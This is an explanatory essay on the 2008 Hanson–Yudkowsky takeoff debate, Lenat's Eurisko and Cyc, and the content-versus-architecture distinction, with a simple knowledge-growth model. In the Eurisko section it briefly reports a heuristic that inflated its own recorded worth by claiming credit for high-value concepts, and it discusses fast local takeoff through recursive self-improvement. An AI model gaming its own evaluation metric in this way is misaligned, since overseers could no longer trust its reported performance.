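# Content versus architecture: the Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute over Cyc

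## The 2008 takeoff debate, Eurisko and Cyc

Cyc is a computer program with a very large store of common-sense knowledge, which people typed in statement by statement in a formal language. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) started the project in 1984 and worked on it until his death. His theory was that AI programs learn slowly because they contain so little knowledge. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed sharply in public about whether Lenat was spending his time well.

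That disagreement was a short part of a longer debate about how AI would advance, which the two men held on the blog Overcoming Bias, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later republished the posts as a book. Its imprint page lists Hanson as an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Yudkowsky as a research fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. One of Yudkowsky's main subjects was recursive self-improvement, in which a system rewrites its own thinking methods so that each gain helps to produce the next.

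### A fast, local takeoff

The book's first chapter is a post by Hanson of 12 November 2008 about an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the process until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly in order to build better ones. The team's ideas were decades ahead of their time, but it displaced almost nobody. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, should do better.

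On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that a fast, local increase in capability was likely at some point in the development of AI, and he called it "foom". By "fast" he meant over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "foom" he meant that the system would become far smarter than anything else around and could quickly develop technology that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the level of single molecules).

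He didn't define "local" separately in that passage, but the earlier posts make its meaning clear. Hanson had listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in a field outruns the others, and Yudkowsky commented that the list should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff". In a global takeoff, many firms and countries advance together, perhaps very quickly, because they trade with and copy one another, while in a local takeoff a single project pulls away from all the rest. A fast, local takeoff is a rise in one AI system's ability, over weeks or hours, that carries it far beyond everything else in the world. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of the scenario object to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

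Not every program that works on itself would take off in this way. In a post of 25 November Yudkowsky used the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Suppose that such a compiler, run on its own code, comes out able to do 20% more work in the same time, and spends the extra time finding further speed-ups. On the simplest assumption each round yields a fifth of the gain before it, so the total runs 20%, 24%, 24.8% and so on:

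$$20\% \times (1 + 0.2 + 0.2^2 + \dots) = \frac{20\%}{1-0.2} = 25\%$$

The process stops at 25%. Yudkowsky borrowed the symbol *k* from nuclear physics for the amount of new improvement each unit of improvement produces. Here *k* is 0.2, and with any constant value below 1 the gains die away. For a more interesting case, he turned to Eurisko, a program Lenat had built before Cyc.

### From AM to Eurisko

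Lenat's first well-known program was AM, the Automated Mathematician, the subject of his 1976 doctoral dissertation at Stanford. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (George Johnson, 1984) describes how it worked. Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. One heuristic was to look for examples of a new concept, and another was to generalize any concept that had few examples. By modifying and combining concepts, AM got from union to addition, then to multiplication and exponentiation. A heuristic for studying the inverse of an interesting function led it from multiplication to divisors, and a heuristic for looking at extreme cases then led it to the primes, the numbers with only two divisors.

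After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. It defined things that do not exist, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected the heuristics, since he had written them for sets and AM was now working on numbers. When he added some new ones, the share rose only slightly.

Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* gave a second reason. AM stored each concept as a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by altering that code. Lisp suits mathematics so well that a small change to a short definition often produces another meaningful definition. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them no longer produced much of value.

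Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 as an attempt at a remedy. It stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, as boxes with labelled slots, so that heuristics could work on other heuristics. Yudkowsky's example is a rule to investigate extreme cases, which Eurisko changed into a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes. Lenat himself said the early results were terrible. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, some of them over a page of code, and random changes to this code nearly always broke it. Over six years he split the two parts into many small slots with separate purposes. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and altered heuristics began to work.

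Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of one trillion credits. Lenat gave Eurisko 146 concepts from the game and left it running at night, through about 10,000 simulated battles. At the 1981 championship, most players brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko designed a fleet of ninety-six ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Lenat won the title with this fleet, though he had never played the game before. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but he won again, and they told him they would end the tournaments if he won a third time.

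Lenat did part of this work himself. Each morning he checked the program's results, encouraged the ideas that looked fruitful and weeded out mistakes. Johnson reported that Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit and the program 40 percent, and said that neither could have won alone.

Eurisko's self-modification also went wrong in ways that bear on the later debate. One new heuristic did nothing useful but kept rising in recorded worth by finding the concepts with the highest worth and entering its own name as their creator. Another was a rule to eliminate all machine-made heuristics, but luckily Eurisko used it early on to eliminate the rule itself. Lenat had also stored the control code in a form that the program could alter, hoping the program would improve it, but he reported that this always resulted in bugs.

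Lenat was nonetheless hopeful in his 1983 paper about where the work was going. Six years later, in *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) asked why learning programs such as Eurisko do not keep going until they become generally intelligent. He answered that people and programs learn mostly at the edge of what they already know, and that Eurisko knew a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. A better learning program would therefore not be enough, and somebody would have to put the knowledge in first.

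### Cyc and how it draws a conclusion

In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Douglas Lenat recalled a meeting at Stanford in early 1984 where about half a dozen researchers, including Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky, tried to estimate how many rules would have to be written by hand to cover what people expect strangers to know already. One multiplied the number of words a fluent speaker needs by the number of things to say about each word. Another counted the statements behind one short encyclopedia article and multiplied by the number of articles. All the estimates came out near a million rules, which would take one person one or two centuries to write. Lenat later concluded that the true figure was at least ten times higher. MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, offered him ten times as many people as he had at Stanford, and he and Mary Shepherd began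 there in September 1984.

An *assertion* is one statement in Cyc, either a fact or a general rule. All the assertions together make up the *knowledge base*. Lenat (1995) gave these examples in *CYC*: people have to be awake to eat; one can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts; and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is no longer a table. Encyclopedias, even those for children, leave such things out because every reader knows them.

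The knowledge base by itself does nothing. A second component, the *inference engine*, is the program that derives new statements from those in the store. It can do so because the assertions are in a formal language based on predicate logic, a notation from philosophy and mathematics for which there are mechanical rules of deduction. In a simplified form that is not Cyc's own notation, the peanut butter example needs these entries:

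- Rule 1: if *x* is a lump of peanut butter, and *y* is one of the halves into which somebody cut *x*, then *y* is a lump of peanut butter.
- Rule 2: if *x* is a table, and *y* is one of the halves into which somebody cut *x*, then *y* is not a table.
- Fact 1: Lump-A is a lump of peanut butter.
- Fact 2: Piece-B is one of the halves into which somebody cut Lump-A.

Suppose a user asks whether Piece-B is a lump of peanut butter. No entry gives the answer, so the engine searches for a rule whose "then" part matches the question. It finds Rule 1, with Piece-B in place of *y*, and then needs an *x* that satisfies both conditions. Fact 2 supplies Lump-A, and Fact 1 confirms that Lump-A is peanut butter, so the answer is yes. If somebody then cuts Piece-B, the same rule covers the quarters. For the halves of a table, the engine would follow the same steps with Rule 2 and answer no. Each step depends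 only on the form of the statements and on which names match.

A general rule can replace a great many specific ones. In 1995, Cyc had about a thousand occupations and one assertion that any two were likely to be independent unless one was a special case of the other. Lenat estimated that without this assertion, the staff would have had to enter another million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons".

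Common sense also has exceptions, which strict logic handles badly. People can usually see a person's nose, but not in total darkness, and they usually cannot see a person's heart, except during heart surgery. Each assertion in Cyc is therefore true only by default, and only within one or more explicit *contexts*, which are sets of background assumptions such as adequate light. Where assertions still conflict, the program gathers and compares the arguments for and against a conclusion. Lenat's team separated what the system knows from how it reasons, in both their code and their thinking.

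Lenat intended the hand-typing to be temporary and called it "priming the pump". Once the knowledge base was large enough, the system was supposed to learn mostly by itself, by reading and by asking people questions. In 1989 he expected this change in about 1994.

### The exchange over Cyc

Cyc came into the debate as an aside. In his post of 25 November 2008, after discussing compilers, Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had built it "before he started wasting his life on Cyc". Eurisko could modify even the rules by which it modified its rules, but its self-improvement still stalled. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of *insight*, by which he meant knowledge that greatly reduces the work needed to solve a wide range of problems.

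Hanson objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had speculated about why Eurisko came to a halt but ignored Lenat's own theory, which was the reason for Cyc. Hanson found the theory "quite plausible" and asked Yudkowsky to at least explain what was wrong with it. Yudkowsky wrote several paragraphs in reply to another of Hanson's comments, about whether office computers raise productivity by more than 10%, but his reply about Lenat consisted only of the titles of five of his earlier posts: "Artificial Addition", "The Nature of Logic", "Truly Part of You", "Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles" and "Detached Lever Fallacy".

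On 1 December, the day Yudkowsky published his definition of foom, Hanson posted "I Heart Cyc". He quoted the exchange so far, inferred Yudkowsky's probable objections from the five posts, and doubted that Lenat would disagree with any of them. He then set out Lenat's theory, defended Cyc as a reasonable project, and argued that if Lenat was right, a takeoff that starts from a better AI design becomes less plausible. At the end he added a passage from a 1993 article by Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha on knowledge as the bottleneck in AI.

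The book prints four comments under the post, two from each man. Yudkowsky opened by asking "You heart *what*?" and proposed testing an AI program by replacing all its English names with meaningless ones and seeing what it could still do. He held that Cyc would fail almost completely. Hanson replied that doing the same to a person would wreck their ability to hold a conversation. Yudkowsky then compared Cyc unfavorably with chimpanzees. The printed exchange over Cyc ends with Hanson's answer that computers already do many things nobody can train a chimpanzee to do, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best ability to work on first. He added, "Surely we just don't know, right?"

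The wider debate continued, and neither man persuaded the other. In 2011 they argued the subject again in person, and Hanson followed with two more posts. MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer, published the collected posts as a book in 2013, with a transcript of the live debate (which the book calls the Jane Street Debate), a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky on the dynamics of AI takeoff. Hanson and Yudkowsky made minor updates and corrections to the posts for the book and kept only the comments by the debate's authors.

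## What counts as content and what counts as architecture

Roughly, *content* is what a system knows: facts, rules, skills and accumulated solutions. *Architecture* is the general machinery it uses to learn, store, retrieve and reason. In the peanut butter example, the rules and facts are content and the inference engine is architecture. Other items are harder to place, and Hanson, Yudkowsky and Cyc's builders each drew the line differently.

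### Three ways to draw the line

In the 1993 passage that Hanson added to his post, Guha and Lenat contrasted content with "empty AIR", where AIR stands for architecture, implementation and representation. The project existed to collect content, and the implementation, meaning the program code, was only scaffolding for that. Representation is the form in which a system holds a statement. They wrote that they changed the code or the language only when some assertion or behaviour did not fit the existing one.

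Cyc's early history shows that representation is distinct from content but affects how much work it takes to add content of a given kind. In *Representation*, part of a review of Cyc, Yuret (1996) explains that the project began with frames, which are records with labelled slots. A frame for Fred might have a slot for his occupation, filled with "plumber". One can write the same fact in logic as occupation(Fred, plumber), so changing the notation doesn't change the content. But frames made it awkward to express that Fred was a plumber only in 1980, or that Mary believes he is one. The staff had to create an extra frame for Fred during that period, or for Fred as Mary sees him, and keep all of Fred's frames consistent. By 1996 the team had given up frames and thought of the knowledge base as a sea of assertions.

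The original plan for Cyc separated content from architecture less clearly. In 1985, Lenat and his co-authors Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd wrote that the knowledge base would include the representation language and the methods for reasoning efficiently over its contents. Their example was the sentence "Grebes have small wings", which could mean that the wings are short in absolute terms, short compared with those of most aquatic birds, or small in proportion to the rest of the grebe. They found six such meanings and made a separate kind of slot for each, defined by its own frame. Each definition is an entry in the knowledge base and also extends the language in which the staff write later entries. Guha and Lenat's division therefore has to depend on what an item does rather than on where the system keeps it.

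Hanson used "content" much more broadly. In "Two Visions of Heritage", a post of 9 December 2008, he described humanity's inheritance as innovations in the design of cells, bodies and minds, and in the processes and habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. Most of this, he wrote, is modular "content" that accumulates steadily within architectures, which also change at times. By "modular" he seems to have meant that pieces of it can be moved. He expected people could later make AIs by transferring the content of minds into new mind architectures. A farmer's habit of rotating crops would be content in this sense, though it is not a statement in any formal language.

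In the live debate of 2011, Hanson went further and told Yudkowsky that he would call most of what could make a mind more powerful "content", though Yudkowsky might call it "architecture". He added that a million little pieces of architecture are a kind of content. This is a different criterion because it sorts improvements by number and size. A thousand small changes to a learning algorithm would then be content, whereas Guha and Lenat would have called them AIR.

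Yudkowsky's scheme has five levels, which Yudkowsky set out in "Recursive Self-Improvement", the post of 1 December 2008 that also defined foom:

- *Metacognitive*: the process that builds the mind. For humans this is natural selection. For an AI it is the programmers and, after some point, perhaps the AI itself.
- *Cognitive*: the algorithms that do the thinking, such as those of the visual cortex. People can't observe these in themselves.
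- *Metaknowledge*: discoveries about how to discover, such as science and mathematics.
- *Knowledge*: for example, how gravity works.
- *Object level*: a particular problem, such as building a bridge.

Yudkowsky illustrated the levels with a programmer who writes a chess program. The programmer uses knowledge of chess and of search methods, metaknowledge about how to solve programming problems, and neural circuitry that natural selection designed. A sufficiently advanced AI could do the job in the same way, except that human programmers would have designed its underlying machinery. Suppose somebody asks the AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm itself, it can install the new one in its own code. It has then changed its own cognitive level by solving an object-level problem, which is what Yudkowsky meant by recursion.

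Architecture corresponds roughly to Yudkowsky's cognitive level. Content corresponds to metaknowledge, knowledge and any stored solutions to object-level problems. Yudkowsky called the boundaries semi-arbitrary. He also conceded that the line between procedures and declared facts in an AI is blurred in theory, although in practice one can often tell the algorithms from the content.

The peanut butter rule shows why the line between content and architecture blurs. The staff can enter it as a statement for the engine to consult, or a programmer can write it as a few lines of code that run whenever somebody asks about half a lump, and the answers are the same. *Regularity Document Generation and Cyc* (1995) reports that worries about the speed of inference led Cyc's designers to a hybrid representation with less emphasis on declared statements and more on custom-made procedures.

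Ten days after the post on levels, Yudkowsky used the word "architecture" more broadly in a list of his positions. He wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, or about "knowledge" of a certain kind, such as knowing to look for causal structure in the world. In this usage, knowledge counts as architecture if it is general enough and governs how a system learns.

### Data, computing power and insight

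Training data are the raw text, images or measurements from which a system learns. An encyclopedia on a disk is only data to a program that can't read. It becomes content once a person or program has extracted what the system can use. Cyc's staff did this by hand. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) give the example of a sentence about a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know at once that "its" refers to the horse. The staff looked for places where a writer had relied on such knowledge and wrote the knowledge down, in this case that horses have heads and barns don't. They then generalized as far as they safely could, here to the rule that animals have heads.

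Hanson used the same distinction when he described Yudkowsky's imagined AI as reinventing everything from "its architecture and raw data", with little need for inherited content. Yudkowsky objected strongly to Hanson's portrait of his views. He did hold that a well-designed mind would need less sensory data and computation than a human does, though it would still need some of each.

Yudkowsky grouped computing power with sensory bandwidth and the number of trials as "optimization resources". He used "optimization efficiency" for how well a mind uses these resources, which depends on its design, knowledge and metaknowledge. Data and computing power are therefore resources, while content and architecture both determine efficiency. The argument over Cyc was mainly about efficiency. Yudkowsky remarked that he would not fear Cyc with its current architecture even if it ran on a computer the size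 of a moon.

An insight can add content or change architecture. Yudkowsky's example is calculus, which makes many kinds of physics problems much easier. A student who learns calculus gains content, while the student's brain keeps using the same basic algorithms. If a programmer had an equally powerful idea about how memories should work and built it into an AI, the result would be a new architecture. Many architectural changes involve no insight, such as a tweak that makes a program retrieve the same assertions 3% faster. Yudkowsky's statement that architecture is "mostly about deep insights" is a claim about how people improve architecture, and it could turn out to be false.

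### Six hard cases

The table applies the three usages to six kinds of item. Guha and Lenat, Hanson, and Yudkowsky did not go through such a list, so most entries are inferred from how they used the words. "Inference rule" has two rows because the phrase has two meanings.

| Item | Guha and Lenat | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact in Cyc | Content | Content | Knowledge level by its form, though he denied that it was real knowledge |
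| An inference rule in Cyc: a general assertion | Content | Content | The same as for a fact |
| An inference rule in Cyc: a step of deduction built into the engine | Architecture | Architecture | Cognitive level |
| A special-purpose reasoning module in Cyc | Architecture | Content, as one of many small pieces | Cognitive level if general; knowledge in the form of a procedure if narrow |
| A Eurisko rule for changing rules | Content | Content | Metaknowledge that also acts at the metacognitive level |
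| A chess opening library | Content | Content | Knowledge, or stored object-level solutions |
| The trained weights of a neural network | Content and AIR together | Mostly content, though not clearly modular | Cognitive and knowledge levels together |

An example from Lenat and Marcus separates the two kinds of inference rule. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and somebody asks Cyc whether the person is smiling. The knowledge base has general assertions such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". The engine assumes that the person is *not* smiling, then combines statements two at a time. From "a daughter is one of a person's children" and "people love their children" it derives that people love their daughters, and then, using the description of the scene, that this person loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps it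 reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption and answers yes. The assertions about love and smiling are content, while the procedure of assuming the opposite and combining statements until they conflict is architecture. If the staff typed a description of that procedure into the knowledge base, the engine would still need a built-in way to apply it, so a system can't consist of content alone.

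The usages differ most over the special-purpose modules. A general theorem prover could in principle work through Cyc's assertions, but very slowly, so the team wrote separate reasoners for particular kinds of problem. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links from city to state to country and so on. One module works out all such chains ahead of time and looks up the answer in a single step. Another applies the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations. The module that can make progress on a problem most efficiently does its part, and the process repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time.

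Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Lenat added in a note that the general theorem prover, used as a last resort, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team had therefore switched it off about ten years earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Guha and Lenat would count the modules as architecture, since they described changes made for efficiency as changes to the language or the architecture. But a new module often came from human expertise. When Cyc got the right answers too slowly, the team showed Cyc's chain of reasoning to experts in the field and asked how they avoided such a roundabout route. The team then turned what the experts knew, such as how to balance chemical equations, into code. This code looks like content in Hanson's sense, and in Yudkowsky's scheme it looks more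 like knowledge written as a procedure than like a general way of thinking. Anyone using Cyc as evidence about the relative importance of content and architecture first has to decide which of the two these 1,100 modules count as.

Eurisko raises a different difficulty. *The Nature of Heuristics* (1981), an earlier paper on the program, lists specialization and generalization among the sources of new heuristics. For instance, a program may notice an exception to a general rule and form a narrower rule that takes precedence over it. Eurisko stored a heuristic for changing other heuristics as one more concept, so it was content. It was also a discovery about how to discover, which makes it metaknowledge in Yudkowsky's terms. And because it changed the program's methods, it did some of what natural selection does for brains. A human scientist can learn a new research method without redesigning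 any neural circuitry, but the levels are much harder to separate in a program that can edit its own methods.

A chess opening library is a list of early positions with good replies, which a program looks up instead of searching for a move. It counts as content under all three usages. A fast enough computer could work out the replies during the game, so content can sometimes replace computing power. Cyc's module for locations also replaces computation with content when it stores its conclusions in advance.

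The weights of a neural network fit none of the three usages well. A neural network consists of many simple units, and the weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. People choose the layout of the units and write the training procedure, which gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The layout and the training procedure are architecture on any of the usages, though machine-learning researchers often use the word for the layout alone. The examples are data. The weights are content because they are what the system has learned, but a language model's weights contain its methods for working through a problem as well as its facts, and nobody designed them to keep the two apart. Lenat and Marcus place such models at the opposite pole from Cyc because essentially none of their knowledge or reasoning is explicit. In Yudkowsky's scheme,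 the training procedure would sit partly at the metacognitive level, since it builds algorithms that no programmer wrote.

### Three questions in one dispute

With these distinctions it is easier to see that Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about several things at once:

- Is lack of content, and not lack of better architecture, what mainly holds AI back? That it is will be called the *bottleneck claim*.
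- Does architecture improve through a few large insights or through many small changes? The *few-insights claim* is that a small number of large architectural insights separates existing AI from human-level AI.
- Are the sentences that people type into a knowledge base knowledge at all?

Hanson found the bottleneck claim plausible, doubted the few-insights claim and treated Cyc's assertions as knowledge. Yudkowsky disagreed with him on all three, which made it easy to mistake an argument about one question for an argument about another. Hanson had asked what was wrong with Lenat's theory, the bottleneck claim, and much of Yudkowsky's reply was that Cyc's knowledge was fake. If so, Cyc was a poor way to supply content, but AI might still be short of content, even more so than Lenat supposed. Yudkowsky's other complaint, that Cyc had no probabilistic reasoning, decision theory, sensing or acting,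 bears more directly on the bottleneck claim, because most of these are machinery rather than content.

One can combine the answers in other ways. A researcher who accepts the bottleneck claim and agrees with Yudkowsky that sentences typed in by hand are worthless might conclude that a system must get its content by reading, seeing and acting. Another might accept that Cyc's assertions are good knowledge and still think that a better learning algorithm would make it unnecessary to type them in.

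The number of insights is a separate matter. In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. He argued that a city works well because people got many details right, so no single theory would let a planner produce a vastly better one all at once. Minds, whose parts also depend on one another in intricate ways, improve gradually for the same reason. Someone could accept this argument but reject the bottleneck claim because they think the missing details are architectural. The bottleneck claim also does not imply that progress must be gradual. Hanson said in 2011 that a computer model of a scanned human brain would be useless until it was accurate enough, and would then have all of the brain's content at once.

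Hanson had kept these questions apart in a post of 10 December 2008. He granted that evolution's clumsiness suggests substantial architectural improvements are available, but added that it doesn't show how much architecture and content each contribute to minds, or how easily anyone could find many powerful improvements quickly. His remark about a million little pieces mixed the questions together again. If every large collection of small improvements is content, then "AI advances by accumulating content" means little more than "AI advances in small steps", and evidence for small steps gives no particular support to Lenat's project. Yudkowsky's phrase about deep insights has the same problem if it is read as a definition, because small improvements then no longer count as architecture and his claim that AI needs few insights can hardly be false. If it is read as a claim about the world, Cyc's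 1,100 modules are a possible counterexample, though Yudkowsky could answer that a system he considered hopeless as an AI is poor evidence about what intelligence requires.

Each question needs its own kind of evidence. The natural way to test the bottleneck claim is to keep a system's architecture fixed, add content and measure how much more the system can do. The few-insights claim depends on how large past improvements in method have been. Whether typed sentences are knowledge depends on what a system can do with them.

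## Hanson's argument that missing knowledge is the bottleneck

Most of the argument in "I Heart Cyc" is in one short paragraph, where Hanson summarized the lesson Lenat had drawn from Eurisko. With one step filled in from Lenat's own writings, it runs as follows:

1. AI systems learn slowly now mainly because they know so little.
2. A system learns new things at the edge of what it already knows.
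3. People therefore have to enter knowledge by hand until a system has enough to learn for itself, by asking questions and reading.
4. Researchers should join in building one large, integrated store of knowledge, and stop starting every project from scratch.
5. Anyone who thinks Lenat created the best AI system ever should seriously consider the lesson he drew from it.

Lenat thought that ignorance slows learning because a system learns at the edge of what it already knows. Hanson didn't state this premise, but the case for typing knowledge in by hand depends on it.

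Hanson concluded only that all this was "a reasonable view", having earlier called Lenat's theory "quite plausible". He listed the complaints people had made about Cyc: its logic-like and language-like notation, its use of encyclopedia articles as a starting point, its focus on answering questions rather than acting, how often the team rebuilt the system, and its secrecy. He thought any project of this size would attract such complaints, and that it wasn't obvious any of Cyc's choices had been seriously wrong. He was defending Cyc as a sensible bet, as he confirmed when he later remarked that "we just don't know", and someone could agree with him and still expect it to fail. Lenat wrote in 1995 that he and Mary Shepherd had begun with little chance of success but had seen no alternative.

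Hanson offered no evidence of his own that missing knowledge is what holds AI systems back, so this part of his case is only as strong as Lenat's.

### Why knowledge might speed up learning

Lenat's evidence came partly from expert systems, programs that solve problems in a narrow field using rules obtained from specialists. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) described an early one, Dendral, which Edward Feigenbaum had helped build at Stanford. Dendral used laboratory measurements to work out how the atoms in a molecule are connected. For a compound with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 possible structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduced these to 14,715,814, rules of thumb for mass spectrometry to 1,284,792, and basic chemistry to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting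 nuclear magnetic resonance measurements then left one.

Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that running 43 million processors in parallel could have given the same speed-up, but that in 1965 it was easier to ask some chemists. They concluded that a program performs well mainly because of its *specific* knowledge of its field. They thought only a small part of that knowledge could be generalized to other fields without losing most of its power.

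Dendral shows that knowledge can replace a great deal of search, but not that knowledge helps a program learn, since people supplied all of its rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum extended the claim to learning by treating learning as a task like any other, which a program will do badly if it knows little. They compared AM and Eurisko to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees to start a major blaze.

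In their 1985 paper on Cyc, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd proposed a mechanism taken from Marvin Minsky. When people meet something new, they usually find the most similar thing they already know and remember the differences. Children sometimes choose the wrong comparison, as when a child asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. Builders of expert systems used a simple version of this method when they copied an existing entry and edited the copy, which was often faster than writing a new one. A store of a few hundred entries often contains nothing close enough to copy, but a good match becomes more likely as the store grows.

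The three authors wanted Cyc to take over some of this work by drawing analogies. Suppose it has matched treating an infection with fighting a war, so that bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If it also has a rule about using infiltrators to undermine the enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, it could suggest that somebody create one, and could make most of the substitutions itself. Each new entry would give it more material for such comparisons.

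This is a plausible account of how knowledge could speed up learning, but in 1985 it was a forecast. The authors were extrapolating from small programs, and they wrote that they had not yet seen any AI system try to acquire knowledge from a large, broad base.

### The circle between reading and common sense

Even if a system needs a great deal of knowledge, it isn't obvious that people have to type it in. A program might read an encyclopedia instead. Lenat explained in 1995 why he had ruled this out, with pairs of sentences like these:

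- "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence."
- "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence."

In the first sentence "they" means the police, and in the second it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both, so readers must be using what they know about police and demonstrators. In "The box is in the pen", a pen is an enclosure, while in "The pen is in the box" it is something to write with. Readers can tell which is meant because they know the rough sizes of boxes and both kinds of pen. A program without this knowledge will misread the texts it is supposed to learn from.

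A program can't easily get the knowledge from other texts either, because writers leave out what every reader knows. Lenat said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021 that a web search finds more mentions of water flowing uphill than downhill. People use water flowing uphill as a metaphor for something unlikely, but they rarely have a reason to write that water flows downhill. A program that judged by how often each phrase appeared would wrongly conclude that water usually flows uphill.

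A program needs common sense to read, but it would have to get that common sense by reading. Lenat saw the same problem in machine learning, since a program learns things close to what it already knows and so has to know something first. His solution was to enter the first million or so statements by hand, which was meant to give the program enough knowledge to start learning on its own.

### How long the typing would take

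Lenat and Feigenbaum sketched a graph of how fast a system could gain knowledge as its store of knowledge grew. The rate of hand entry is roughly constant. Learning by conversation and reading starts slower but speeds up as the store grows, until it reaches the limit of what humanity knows. Learning by discovery also speeds up and can continue past that limit. They placed every program ever written, including Eurisko, so far to the left of the graph that its learning curve was almost flat. They expected the hand-entry stage to take about ten years and $50 million.

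A simple equation shows how much depends on the steepness of the learning curve. Neither Hanson nor Lenat wrote it down, and the numbers in it are only illustrative. Let *K* be the number of assertions in the store, *h* the number that the staff add each year, and *c* the number of new assertions the system learns each year for every one it already has. Then

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = h + cK,$$

and if the store starts out empty,

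$$K(t) = \frac{h}{c}\left(e^{ct} - 1\right).$$

Learning overtakes hand entry when *cK* equals *h*, so at a store of *h*/*c* assertions. This happens after (ln 2)/*c* years, or about 0.69/*c*. If the staff enter 100,000 assertions a year, two values of *c* give the following results:

| | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Store when learning overtakes hand entry | 1 million | 10 million |
| Years until then | about 7 | about 69 |
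| Store after 7 years (0.7 million typed) | 1.01 million | 0.73 million |
| Store after 24 years (2.4 million typed) | 10.0 million | 2.7 million |

Suppose *c* is 0.01. After 24 years, Cyc's age when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it, a project of this kind would be learning about 27,000 assertions a year while its staff typed in 100,000. It would be exactly on course but would need another 45 years, so it would be true to reply that it didn't have enough content yet. To an outsider, though, it would look like a project that would always depend on typing.

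Counting what the system learns without help would measure *c*, but a low value would not settle the matter. Lenat expected a critical mass, which means that *c* is close to zero in a small store and rises later. A low value today is therefore weak evidence of the value at ten times the size, and a defender can always claim that the critical mass lies above the present total.

Lenat's estimates were compatible with this. The figure of a million was an estimate of everything people know in common. Minsky, for instance, supposed that a person stores four things an hour in long-term memory from birth to adulthood, which over 200,000 hours comes to 800,000. None of these estimates was of how much is needed to *start* learning by reading, which could be much less. Children learn a lot from conversation long before they know what an adult knows. After five or six years of work, Lenat raised his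 estimate of the total about tenfold. In 2021 he said that Cyc had enough to prime the pump, and that what it still had to learn for itself might be the last 2% or the last 99%.

The excuse gets weaker each time somebody uses it, though. Suppose someone starts by giving a 20% chance each to a critical mass of 100,000, one million, ten million and 100 million assertions, and to there being no critical mass. If the store reaches ten million and the system still doesn't learn much by itself, that rules out the first three possibilities and raises the chance that there is no critical mass from 20% to 50%. These numbers are also invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them.

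The equation also shows where Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed. The number *c* depends on how well the system's machinery turns old knowledge into new, so it is largely a matter of architecture. Raising *c* from 0.01 to 0.1 moves the crossover from year 69 to year 7. Hiring ten times as many people gets the store to any given size sooner but doesn't move the crossover, because the system then has ten times as much typing to overtake. Lenat was betting that existing methods of learning would give a good value of *c* once the store was large enough. If Yudkowsky was right that Cyc lacked most of the machinery of thought, *c* would stay near zero at any size.

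### How well the steps hold up

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that researchers already understood deduction, induction, analogy and the other ways of reasoning well enough, and that intelligence needed no "sophisticated, as-yet-unknown control structure". They judged that Eurisko's methods were "probably adequate" and that its small initial knowledge base had held it back. The direct test would have been to give Eurisko a far larger knowledge base and see whether it learned faster, but no such knowledge base existed.

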